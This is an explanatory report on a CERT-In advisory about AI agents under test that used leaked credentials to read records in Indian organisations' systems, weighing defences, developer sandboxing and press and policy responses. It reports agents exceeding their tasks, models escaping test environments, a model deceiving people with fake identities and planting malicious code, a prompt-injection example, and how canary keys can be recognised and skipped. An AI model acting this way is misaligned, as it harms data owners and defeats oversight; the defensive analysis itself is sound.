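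Business Standard didn't quote any of the four executives telling organisations to search for leaked keys and cancel them. Sharma's "secure credentials" came closest. Cancelling a key doesn't require a new product, so vendors have less reason to recommend it, although the executives may have said more than the newspaper printed. Some independent evidence supports this step, since about half of the keys that Demir and colleagues reported to website owners disappeared within two weeks.

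### Would prevention have kept the agents out?

The two main preventive measures work differently on the three ways in that CERT-In described.

| Way in | Find and replace exposed credentials | Narrow the permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Application configuration | Keeps the agent out | Limits what it can read |
| Public code | Keeps the agent out | Limits what it can read |
| Permissive cloud role | Helps only if the agent used a leaked key or token | Keeps the agent out or limits what it can read |

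Suppose the furniture retailer finds the access key that its programmer published by mistake. It should create a new key, give it to the invoice program, check that the program still works, and only then cancel the old key, because cancelling it first would stop the nightly accounts. An agent that then finds the old key gets an error message.

Replacing a password can also help with detection, because PostgreSQL logs failed logins by default but not successful ones. If the retailer changes a leaked database password, the next agent to try the old one may leave a log entry.

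The search must cover every old version of the code and every configuration file, and even then it will miss some credentials, especially database passwords. The retailer's contractor may also have copied the password into a repository that the retailer doesn't know about. Replacing all credentials on a schedule would limit the damage from leaks that nobody finds, if the retailer knows which programs use each credential.

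How quickly the retailer finds and replaces leaked keys also matters. If it searches once a week and needs two days to replace whatever it finds, a key that leaks on a random day stays usable for about five and a half days on average. Demir and colleagues found keys exposed on websites for 12 months. If outsiders try each exposed key at random times, about once a year on average, the probability that at least one gets in during an exposure of *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*), which is 63% for 12 months and about 1.5% for five and a half days.

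The rate of once a year is made up, and for some leaks it is far too low. Xebia's engineer published a key on GitHub and strangers were using it within 80 seconds, so a weekly search would not have stopped them. AI agents under test look for data relevant to a task, and may come across a particular key months after it leaks. A slow clean-up can therefore keep out many of these agents, but not criminals who watch for new keys.

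The retailer could also set its database to accept connections only from the web shop's server, so that a copied password wouldn't work from anywhere else. This works even for passwords that no search finds. It is harder to do for programs whose network addresses change often, and it fails if the intruder takes over the server.

Narrower permissions would have helped less in the retailer's case. The published key gave access to everything in storage, so a narrow role would have protected the payroll and the contracts. But the agent was looking for invoices, which the invoice program needs to read, so the agent could have read the same 300 files even with a perfectly designed role.

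The permissive cloud roles in the disclosed cases are harder to assess because CERT-In did not specify whether they allowed too much or could be used by too many people. An AWS role, for example, has one list of who may use it and another of what it allows. If the list of users is too broad, an outsider may be able to use the role without a leaked key, and correcting that list would shut the agent out. If only the list of permissions is too broad, the agent still needs a key or token, and correcting that list would only limit what the agent can read.

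Removing unused applications would have stopped an agent that found its password in a forgotten application's configuration, but only if the organisation had also cancelled the password. Otherwise a copy in old public code would still have worked.

### Would better monitoring have revealed them?

Retaining logs, as Sharma advised, would not have helped much unless the organisation had already turned on logging of file reads. Even then, the probability of catching an agent is roughly the probability that the log records something unusual, multiplied by the probability that the software flags it and the probability that a person who gets the alert acts on it.

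Suppose an organisation logs 90% of such intrusions, its software flags 70% of those it logs, and its staff act on 50% of the real alerts. It then catches 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 32% of them. Buying software that flags 95% would raise this to 43%, while keeping the old software and training staff to act on 90% of the real alerts would raise it to 57%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Sharma's rehearsal at two in the morning may help more than another product. An organisation that already handles its alerts well but doesn't log file reads would gain more from changing its logging.

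Iyer's demand for evidence is probably the most useful advice for a company about to buy monitoring software. The furniture retailer could use a real key belonging to the invoice program to read 300 invoices at noon from a newly rented server. It would learn whether the software raises an alert, how long that takes and whether anyone responds. The retailer shouldn't tell the vendor the date, because the vendor could make the software more sensitive for that day.

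One successful demonstration is weak evidence that the software works. If it catches all *n* independent test intrusions, the lowest detection rate compatible with that result at the 95% level is 0.05^(1/*n*), or 5% when *n* is 1.

| Test intrusions, all caught | Lowest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

The retailer should vary the key, the time and the amount of data from test to test, because ten identical tests are not really independent. It should also count false alarms over a few ordinary weeks. Software that flags everything would catch every test intrusion, but the staff would soon stop reading its alerts.

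Published studies don't settle how well such software works in practice. Nandan and Brautbar couldn't estimate how many attacks their method missed, and Mandiant's 52% figure covers all kinds of intrusion and monitoring.

The evidence on detecting the leak itself is slightly better. AWS caught Xebia's key within about a minute, but it had restricted only 12% of the working user keys that Truffle Security examined. That percentage probably understates the share of leaks AWS detects, because a key drops out of the sample if its owner cancels it after a warning. Even so, thousands of leaked keys were working without any restriction, so organisations can't rely on their cloud platform alone to find leaks.

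Even a good alert might have come too late to protect the first records. But CERT-In found that agents reused the same exposed credential, so an organisation that noticed the first operation and cancelled the credential in time could have stopped the later ones.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake password or key that an organisation plants where an intruder might look. The organisation never gives it to a program or employee, and it gives access to nothing of value. Any attempt to use it sets off an alarm.

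Canaries avoid most of the false alarms of ordinary monitoring. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a canary, so the organisation doesn't have to learn what normal use looks like. The remaining false alarms come from events such as a new developer trying a canary key out of curiosity or a security team forgetting that it planted one.

To set up a decoy key on a cloud platform, the retailer could create a separate account with no data in it, issue a key for that account and turn on all logging. The logging would cost very little because the account normally has no traffic. The retailer would then put the key in a configuration file under a tempting name, such as "invoice archive", and have any use of the key trigger a phone call to someone who can act.

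The chance of catching an agent depends on how many real keys and how many canaries it finds. Suppose an agent finds *r* working keys and *c* canaries, tries them in random order, and stops once a real key works. The probability that it tries a canary before a real key is *c*/(*c* + *r*). With three canaries, that is 75% if there is one real key and 38% if there are five. Removing real keys therefore makes the canaries more effective and also closes security gaps.

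An actual agent wouldn't choose at random. If it needs invoices, it will probably try the key labelled "invoices" first, so a canary's name affects how likely the agent is to try it. An agent may also suspect a trap, and some tools can recognise canaries. An AWS key's identifier encodes the number of the account that issued it, so a tool with a list of accounts known to issue canaries can skip keys from those accounts. The agents in the disclosed cases showed no sign of trying to hide, and an agent that isn't worried about being caught has less reason to avoid a suspicious key.

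Where to put the canary depends on what the organisation wants to know. If it publishes one on GitHub, automated scripts will probably try it within minutes, and the alarm will show only that such scripts exist. A canary in a private file is much more informative because its use means an outsider has read the file.

This could have helped especially with exposed configuration files. Suppose the retailer puts a canary next to the real password in every configuration file it creates, and a contractor accidentally publishes one of the files. A minute later, one of the scripts that make public canaries so noisy tries the canary, and the retailer learns from the alarm which file has leaked. It can then replace the real password, perhaps months before an AI agent finds it. The method is less reliable if the canary is a database password, because scripts are less likely to recognise and try it.

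Canaries would not have caught an agent that went straight to a real key or got in through a permissive role. An organisation can also plant decoy files to catch an intruder who is already reading files, but it then has to log file reads.

The fake credentials that CERT-In advises developers to use in tests let an agent practise without access to anyone's real system, which is a different purpose from that of canaries. Business Standard quoted no executive as recommending canaries.

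### Rules for an organisation's own agents

Much of the advice that followed the advisory concerned agents that a company chooses to use, such as one that answers customers' emails. A company can give such an agent its own account, restrict it and require approval for important steps. The agents in the disclosed cases came from outside. The retailer could not have given the intruder its own account, because the intruder appeared in its systems as the invoice program. It also could not have required a human to approve the intruder's actions.

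*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance on the Australian government's cybersecurity website, shows what such rules are for. In one example, a company uses an agent to monitor its email. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent follows them and downloads malware. According to the guidance, agents' dependence on tools, outside data and stored memory also gives attackers more to target. These risks are serious, but a company that had never used an AI agent could still have been among CERT-In's affected organisations.

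Some of the advice helps in both situations if a company applies it to every account. Business Standard quoted Sharma as saying that companies should focus on visibility and accountability for human and non-human identities. The retailer's invoice program has a non-human identity, and monitoring it properly might have exposed the agent. Rules for a company's own agents could also prevent some leaks, since an agent that writes code can publish a password by accident, as a programmer can.

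Arya's rule would have been more useful to the AI developers. If a developer had required approval before its agent used a credential the developer had not issued, a person could have stopped the agent before it entered the database. But the rule might have failed if the developer had looked only for actions that change something. Reading a customer's record doesn't change the database, so it can seem low-risk. It is also irreversible, because deleting the AI company's copy later doesn't undo the disclosure.

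### Could the AI developers have stopped the agents?

The developers were in a better position than the organisations to prevent intrusions because they controlled the agents. One well-designed limit set by a developer could have protected every organisation that developer's agents might visit, including those that didn't know they had leaked a key.

Restricting network access could have been the most powerful limit. In the strictest version, the developer blocks all outgoing connections except those to listed addresses. But CERT-In wrote that the disclosed activity happened during research and evaluation on the internet, so some of the tests may have needed a connection. A list can still help in such tests. If the agent can visit a code-hosting site but not unknown databases, it can read a leaked password but can't use it to log in to one of those databases.

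Access to cloud storage is harder to restrict, because a rule that lets the agent reach a platform's storage service may let it reach every customer's files there unless the developer also limits which accounts or folders it can open. Blocking only uploads and changes would not have prevented the disclosed access, because the agents read data.

Restrictions can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment without direct internet access before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that Anthropic thought they lacked. A small program that tries to reach an outside website before each test, and cancels the test if it connects, would easily have caught Anthropic's mistake. It would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the models got out through an unknown flaw during the test.

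Blocking third parties' credentials is the measure that most directly matches what happened in India. A developer could route all of an agent's traffic through a gateway that permits logins only with credentials the developer issued. This is difficult to do completely because most connections are encrypted and the gateway has to recognise every credential format that services accept. A developer could start with the common formats and refuse connections the gateway can't read, though this would make some tests impossible.

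Erasing an agent's memory between runs would not be enough, because CERT-In found that agents worked out the exposed credential again. The developer would need a list of forbidden credentials and systems that applied to all runs, and someone would have to notice the first use of a credential or system to add it to the list.

Using fake credentials in tests would probably have helped less, because the agents used credentials that Indian organisations had exposed, not real ones from a developer's test. Fake credentials could still make monitoring easier, since a developer that knows every credential it has planted can treat a successful login with any other credential as a likely intrusion.

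Short-lived identities and tamper-resistant logs mainly help after an intrusion. With a separate identity for each run, the developer can trace a suspicious connection to one agent and one task, then use the logs to see which records that agent read. The logs would have limited the damage only if the developer had checked them while its agents were running, since an alert during the first operation could have prevented the later ones.

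Prompt notification is the only measure on the list that resembles how the disclosed cases came to light. It can make up for poor monitoring, but only if someone reads the warning, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours. Organisations can avoid such a delay cheaply by publishing an address for security reports and checking it several times a day.

CERT-In's advice that an organisation treat its systems as compromised after such a warning is sensible even if the agent read only a few records, because other people could have found the credential it used. A criminal may have used the same password months earlier, and the AI company's records would not show it. An organisation that changes only the password named in the warning takes the same risk as victims of the criminal campaign who made incomplete repairs, to whom CERT-In saw attackers return within days.

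### What could a small firm afford?

Small firms often lack the security budgets of multinational companies, and many rely on old or unpatched software, according to Tsaaro's *The CERT-In High Severity Advisory on Frontier AI and Agentic Cyber Risks*. Tsaaro gave no spending figures, and as a consultancy it benefits if small firms seek help. The broad point is still plausible, and it affects which of the recommended measures these firms can use.

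Most of the firms can't monitor their systems continuously with their own staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five to cover illness and holidays. A furniture retailer with 30 employees won't hire that many. It could pay an outside service that watches many companies at once, but some of these services, such as Expel's for Google Cloud, don't look for intruders in the logs of file reads.

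Logging may be affordable, depending on the traffic. Suppose a platform charges ten US cents for every 100,000 reads it records. The retailer's invoice program reads 5,000 files a night, or 150,000 a month, so logging them would cost 15 cents. A busy web shop that reads 3,000 files a minute would pay about $130 a month, plus storage. To reduce the bill, the shop could log only the folders that contain personal data and leave out the product photographs.

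Free programs can search for leaked keys. Working out what each key is for takes more work, especially if the person who set it up has left. A small firm has fewer programs to check than a bank, but it may have nobody who understands them. If a contractor built its systems, the firm may have to pay the contractor to replace the keys, and it should ask in advance what that would cost.

If such a firm can pay for only a few days' work, it should probably replace its exposed keys first, then narrow the roles that can open personal data. After that, it could turn on logging for that data and plant a few canaries that alert the owner by phone. An agent might still get in with a password that nobody had found, and the firm might still not notice until an AI company wrote to it.

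## How did the press and policy commentators respond?

Most reports correctly stated that the affected organisations had not noticed the AI agents, and several put this at or near the top. The clearest mistake was Business Standard's claim that "most" of the companies were unaware. Critics objected that CERT-In did not say who was involved. Policy writers cited the incidents to argue for compulsory reporting, cooperation with the United States and security rules for AI agents, though some of these proposals would have made little difference in the disclosed cases.

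### How prominent was the failure to detect?

Two news agencies supplied much of the early coverage. Newspapers often reprint an agency's text and write only the headline and the line beneath it. The New Indian Express had posted the Press Trust of India's report on its website by 7:52 on the morning after the advisory. The failure to detect the intrusions appeared directly under the headline and again in the fifth paragraph. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), published about five hours later, carried the same line above the same agency report.

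Reuters gave less space to the victims' failure to detect the intrusions. Its report in The Straits Times used "undetected" in the first sentence but did not explain it until the sixth paragraph. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, kept Reuters' headline about rogue agents breaking in and put the AI companies' voluntary disclosures in the line below. Anyone who read only those two lines would not have learned that the victims had missed the intrusions.

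Among other outlets, Kanchwala's headline was about access without permission, while Hindustan Times led with the two kinds of attacker and the old security gaps they used. The trade press focused more on detection. *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026) appeared in eSecurity Planet, whose readers include people who buy and run monitoring software.

| Report | Date | Most prominent mention of the failure to detect |
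|---|---|---|
| Abdullahi | 20 October | Headline |
| The New Indian Express | 16 October | Line under the headline |
| Business Standard | 16 October | Line under the headline, as "most" |
| Pereira | 30 October | Introduction above the article |
| The Straits Times | 16 October | First sentence |
| Kanchwala | 16 October | Not in the headline or summary |
| Hindustan Times | 16 October | Not in the headline or summary |

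### What did the reports get wrong?

Business Standard attributed the word "most" to CERT-In in both the subheading and the text of its article. Eight days later, *Why India's Cyber Agency Is Worried About AI Agents* (Aryan, 2026) repeated it on the news site Rediff. Aryan had also written the Business Standard article, so the Rediff article is not independent confirmation.

The difference affects any estimate of how well Indian organisations monitor their systems. If ten organisations were affected and none noticed, the 95% upper bound on the detection rate would be 26%, by the method used earlier. If "most" failed to notice, as many as four of the ten could have noticed, which would raise the upper bound to about 70%.

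Business Standard also cited experts who concluded that companies lacked full visibility into their networks despite having the most advanced technology. CERT-In did not say what security software the affected organisations had. Some may have had very little, in which case the incidents don't show that advanced monitoring failed.

Press coverage also narrowed CERT-In's account in two smaller ways. Business Standard called the models "frontier" models, but CERT-In's description of the disclosed cases refers only to "models", which could include smaller or older ones. Reuters' headline referred to Indian "firms" and Business Standard to "companies", while CERT-In wrote "organizations", which could also cover a ministry or a public hospital. That possibility is realistic, since the victim in the Australian case was a government agency.

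Reuters also seems to have presented a finding by CERT-In as an admission by the AI companies. It reported that the companies had disclosed that their agents exceeded the authorisation of their tasks. In the advisory, CERT-In wrote that the companies had reported their models reaching live Indian systems, but it later stated in its own voice that the agents had exceeded their authorisation. The companies may well have told CERT-In this too, but the advisory doesn't establish that they did. In a dispute over compensation, a company's own admission would probably carry more weight than an agency's summary.

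Reuters also slightly misreported the criminal campaign, saying that attackers returned to victims with poorly repaired systems "at greater depth", where CERT-In wrote "at greater scale". Greater depth suggests that the attackers got further into the same systems, while greater scale could mean that they attacked more systems.

### Did the agents "break in"?

Reuters' headline described "rogue" agents that "broke into" live systems. CERT-In's account of the disclosed cases says that the models "had reached" the systems and calls what they did unauthorised access, but uses neither of Reuters' expressions.

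Deshmukh compared the security gaps to leaving the front door unlocked or writing a password on a sticky note. An owner who does either has been careless but has not invited anyone in. Whether entering with a key counts as a break-in is partly a matter of taste, but many people would call it one if a stranger found a house key in the street, let himself in and read the owner's letters, even if he damaged nothing.

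"Broke into" is therefore defensible, but it can mislead readers about the remedy. It suggests that the agents overcame a defence, so a manager might buy a stronger one. In the cases CERT-In described, it would often have been better to cancel an exposed password. "Reached" understates the intrusion, because it does not make clear that an agent read confidential records. Kanchwala's "accessed" and "without permission" are less vivid but more accurate.

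"Rogue" fits in the limited sense that the agents went beyond their assigned tasks. But it suggests that they had plans of their own, and CERT-In reported nothing about why they acted as they did. The word can also draw attention away from the developers, who gave the agents their goals and internet connections.

CERT-In's own language was also inconsistent, and it gave some encouragement to journalists who chose dramatic words. The advisory opens by calling the AI agent "the attacker" in all the incidents, but its title calls agents "attack vectors", a term that normally refers to the routes or methods an attacker uses. "The attacker" is a poor description of a test that went wrong, and the attackers in the criminal campaign were people.

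### Did outlets merge the two kinds of incident?

In the main agency reports, Reuters introduced the criminal campaign as "a second set of cases", and the Press Trust of India also kept it separate from the other cases. Hindustan Times organised its whole explainer around the distinction.

Pereira's article, which blurred the two, also included details that CERT-In had not reported about these cases. It reported that the agents had executed commands and used tools during the intrusions, which closely resembles CERT-In's general definition of an AI agent. It also reported "data exfiltration" (the removal of data from a system). That is a reasonable inference, but CERT-In wrote only that the agents had read records.

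Pereira then added in the introduction that smaller Indian lenders had reportedly lost ₹300 crore (3 billion rupees) to cyberattacks in two months. CERT-In's account of the incidents gives no financial losses and does not mention lenders. People could easily assume that the AI agents had caused the losses, because the figure appeared beside the news about them.

CERT-In's list of weaknesses covers all the incidents together, so even a careful writer could have trouble interpreting it. Deshmukh's version includes unencrypted payment keys, forgotten test interfaces and administrators' pages without two-factor authentication. Nobody outside the investigation can tell which of these an agent under test used and which only the criminals used.

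### Should CERT-In have named those involved?

In a post that followed an analysis in The Hindu, Deshmukh argued that CERT-In must name the companies and AI developers responsible and publish details of every reported intrusion. Deshmukh also called on the IT ministry to investigate and to develop policies that protect Indian systems. CERT-In is part of that ministry, so the ministry would partly be investigating how its own agency had handled the disclosures.

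Deshmukh went too far in writing that the advisory did not properly explain whether agents had accessed Indian citizens' personal data. CERT-In did say that the records included personal data, though it did not say whose.

A more serious worry was that the victims might not know what had happened to them. That is mainly a reason to tell the victims, which CERT-In could do privately. Publicly naming an AI company would not help them much. If the furniture retailer learned that a certain company's agents had entered Indian systems, it still wouldn't know whether they had entered its own database. To find out, it would need the times of the connections and the addresses they came from. CERT-In could publish those without naming anybody, although an address might reveal which company had used it.

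If an AI agent has read a clinic's files, a private warning to the clinic helps patients only if the clinic tells them, and the general duty to do so does not begin until May 2027. Naming the clinic would tell patients more than naming the AI company would.

The main argument for naming the AI companies is accountability. Customers and regulators could ask a named company whether it had deleted its copies of the records and what it had changed in its tests. Withholding the names also leaves every developer under suspicion, including those whose agents never entered an Indian system.

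There are good arguments for withholding victims' names, at least for a time. Naming a victim shows criminals where to look, because an organisation that left one key in public code may have left others. Incomplete repairs had already led to repeat attacks in the criminal campaign.

Publicity could also discourage AI companies from reporting. Suppose they find 100 intrusions, and report 80 if CERT-In keeps the companies' names secret but only 50 if it publishes them. The public would learn more about 50 cases, but 30 organisations would lose what may be their only warning. These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. The loss of reports matters more when victims can't detect intrusions themselves.

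The companies' behaviour abroad suggests that publicity does not always deter them from disclosing intrusions. OpenAI has apologised for the Australian intrusion, and Reuters counted at least four cases in 2026 in which Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked outside systems. However, both companies named themselves, and a company that publishes its own account can choose the wording and often the timing, which it can't do if CERT-In names it. Deshmukh's search suggests that no leading AI company had publicly disclosed an Indian case by 20 October, even if it had reported one to CERT-In.

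These arguments don't justify all of CERT-In's silence. It could have published the number of incidents, the months in which they happened and the typical delay before disclosure without exposing any victim. It could also name the AI companies after a fixed period, such as 90 days, to give victims time to replace their credentials, though this might still discourage some companies from reporting.

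### Ravindran and Joshi on reporting and monitoring

Indian writers were already debating stricter rules before the advisory. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), published on 23 September, described a debate renewed after incidents abroad, over binding oversight and independent testing. That month B. Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and Jayat Joshi called for independent checks of AI systems, tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting. They returned to the subject on 22 October, a week after CERT-In's advisory.

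Ravindran and Joshi argued that disclosure by AI companies would not be an adequate security strategy, even if every company disclosed every incident. This seems right, because disclosure comes only after the access, sometimes months after. They also did not want any one class of institutions, public or private, to bear the whole burden of managing the risk.

Mandatory reporting would, on paper, remove a company's choice about whether to disclose an intrusion, but it would be hardest to enforce where victims notice nothing. Suppose a company that hides an intrusion faces a fine of 100 million rupees. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else discovers it, the expected fine is 50 million rupees. If the chance is 1%, the expected fine is 1 million rupees, which a large company might accept to avoid bad publicity. Employees could also reveal the intrusion, but a regulator can't count on that.

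Inspections would make the duty more effective. The law could require developers to keep records of their agents' test runs and let inspectors examine a random sample. If inspectors check 10% of the runs and recognise every intrusion they see, a company hiding five intrusions in five separate runs would have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being caught. Inspectors might be able to check far more than 10%, given how quickly Anthropic found its three incidents. They would still need legal access to the records, which is hard to get if the company has no office in India.

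An example in the column suggests that outsiders can catch some stray agents that use exposed credentials, without relying on companies' own records. In early October, independent researchers traced a group of agents on Tencent Cloud, a Chinese platform, that had tried more than 2,600 times to collect data from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. The agents sometimes used credentials from a public code repository, and were reportedly part of an evaluation team's tests. But 2,600 attempts on one service leave far more evidence than a single query to a private database, so better national monitoring would probably find the most active agents first.

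The Amap case also complicates the call for independent checks, because the disclosed Indian intrusions happened during research and evaluation. More testing could cause more intrusions unless testers isolate their agents properly, and outside evaluators can make the same mistakes as developers. Ravindran and Joshi praised CERT-In for asking evaluation agencies, as well as developers and research labs, to isolate their tests from other networks. Any law requiring independent checks should include the same condition.

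Tiered access rules would presumably give the most capable models only to approved users. They would not have prevented the disclosed cases, because a developer has full access to its own model. They might have slightly hindered the criminal campaign if the attackers' open-source kits relied on a commercial model, but CERT-In did not say which models the kits used.

The introduction above the column is less reliable than the column itself. It refers to self-propagating AI malware "spotted recently in India and abroad", but CERT-In's account of the Indian incidents does not mention malware that copies itself. Ravindran and Joshi said specialists at an AI lab had demonstrated "AI worms" in a controlled setting.

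### Goswamy on India and the United States

On 16 November the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*. Goswamy (2026) described the two governments' response as an early test of whether they can manage the risks of frontier AI together.

The article's summary refers to India's "first cyber incident" carried out by an AI agent rather than a human, but CERT-In reported several incidents at once and did not say which came first. Reuters more accurately describes CERT-In's report as the first official account of this kind from India.

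The argument for cooperation is strongest if American companies ran the agents, but CERT-In has not said that they did. The Amap case shows that agents on a Chinese cloud platform can cause similar trouble. If the companies behind the Indian cases were Chinese or Indian, the US response would be little evidence of how well the US and Indian governments work together.

If the developers were American, Washington could help CERT-In enforce its demands for their records. An agreement requiring American developers to preserve the records of an intrusion and release them to CERT-In within, say, ten days would solve that enforcement problem. CERT-In received the voluntary disclosures without any publicly known agreement like this, so India may need the least help with getting the first warning.

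India was in talks with the United States for access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing to test the security of critical digital infrastructure, according to *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), a 3 July report by the Indian news agency IANS. Such access could help Indian organisations find their weaknesses before an agent does. It might also make the government more reluctant to criticise American AI companies in public, though there is no evidence that this influenced the advisory.

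Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026), published 11 days before the advisory, reported that experts had called for India-specific rules on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks rather than a copy of the US approach. The two approaches are compatible, because India could decide for itself what AI companies must report and still need American help to enforce the rule.

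### Tewari on loss of control

Manish Tewari, a member of parliament from the opposition Congress party, took up the subject in a newspaper column on 28 November, *Agentic AI* (Tewari, 2026). He argued that the government should look beyond AI-generated content, which had dominated public debate but accounted for only a fraction of the risk. He called for security and resilience requirements for cases in which people lose control of AI agents, with measures to make such incidents less likely and less harmful.

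The disclosed cases support the first point, because rules requiring labels on artificial images or the removal of deepfakes would not have stopped an agent from logging in to a database.

Tewari's leading example came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used several fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. The disclosed Indian cases are different in that CERT-In reported no deception by the agents. An agent trained never to lie about its identity might still use a password it found in public code.

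The proposed requirements would also need to specify who must meet them. A rule covering only AI developers, or only the organisations that hold the data, would leave out much of what CERT-In recommended in October.

"Loss of control" may also be the wrong test for deciding which incidents the rules cover. The agents in the disclosed cases exceeded their assigned tasks, so those cases would probably qualify. But if a developer carelessly told an agent to collect invoices from any database it could open, the retailer could lose the same 300 invoices without the developer losing control of the agent. A rule based on whether an agent entered a system without the system owner's permission would cover both cases.
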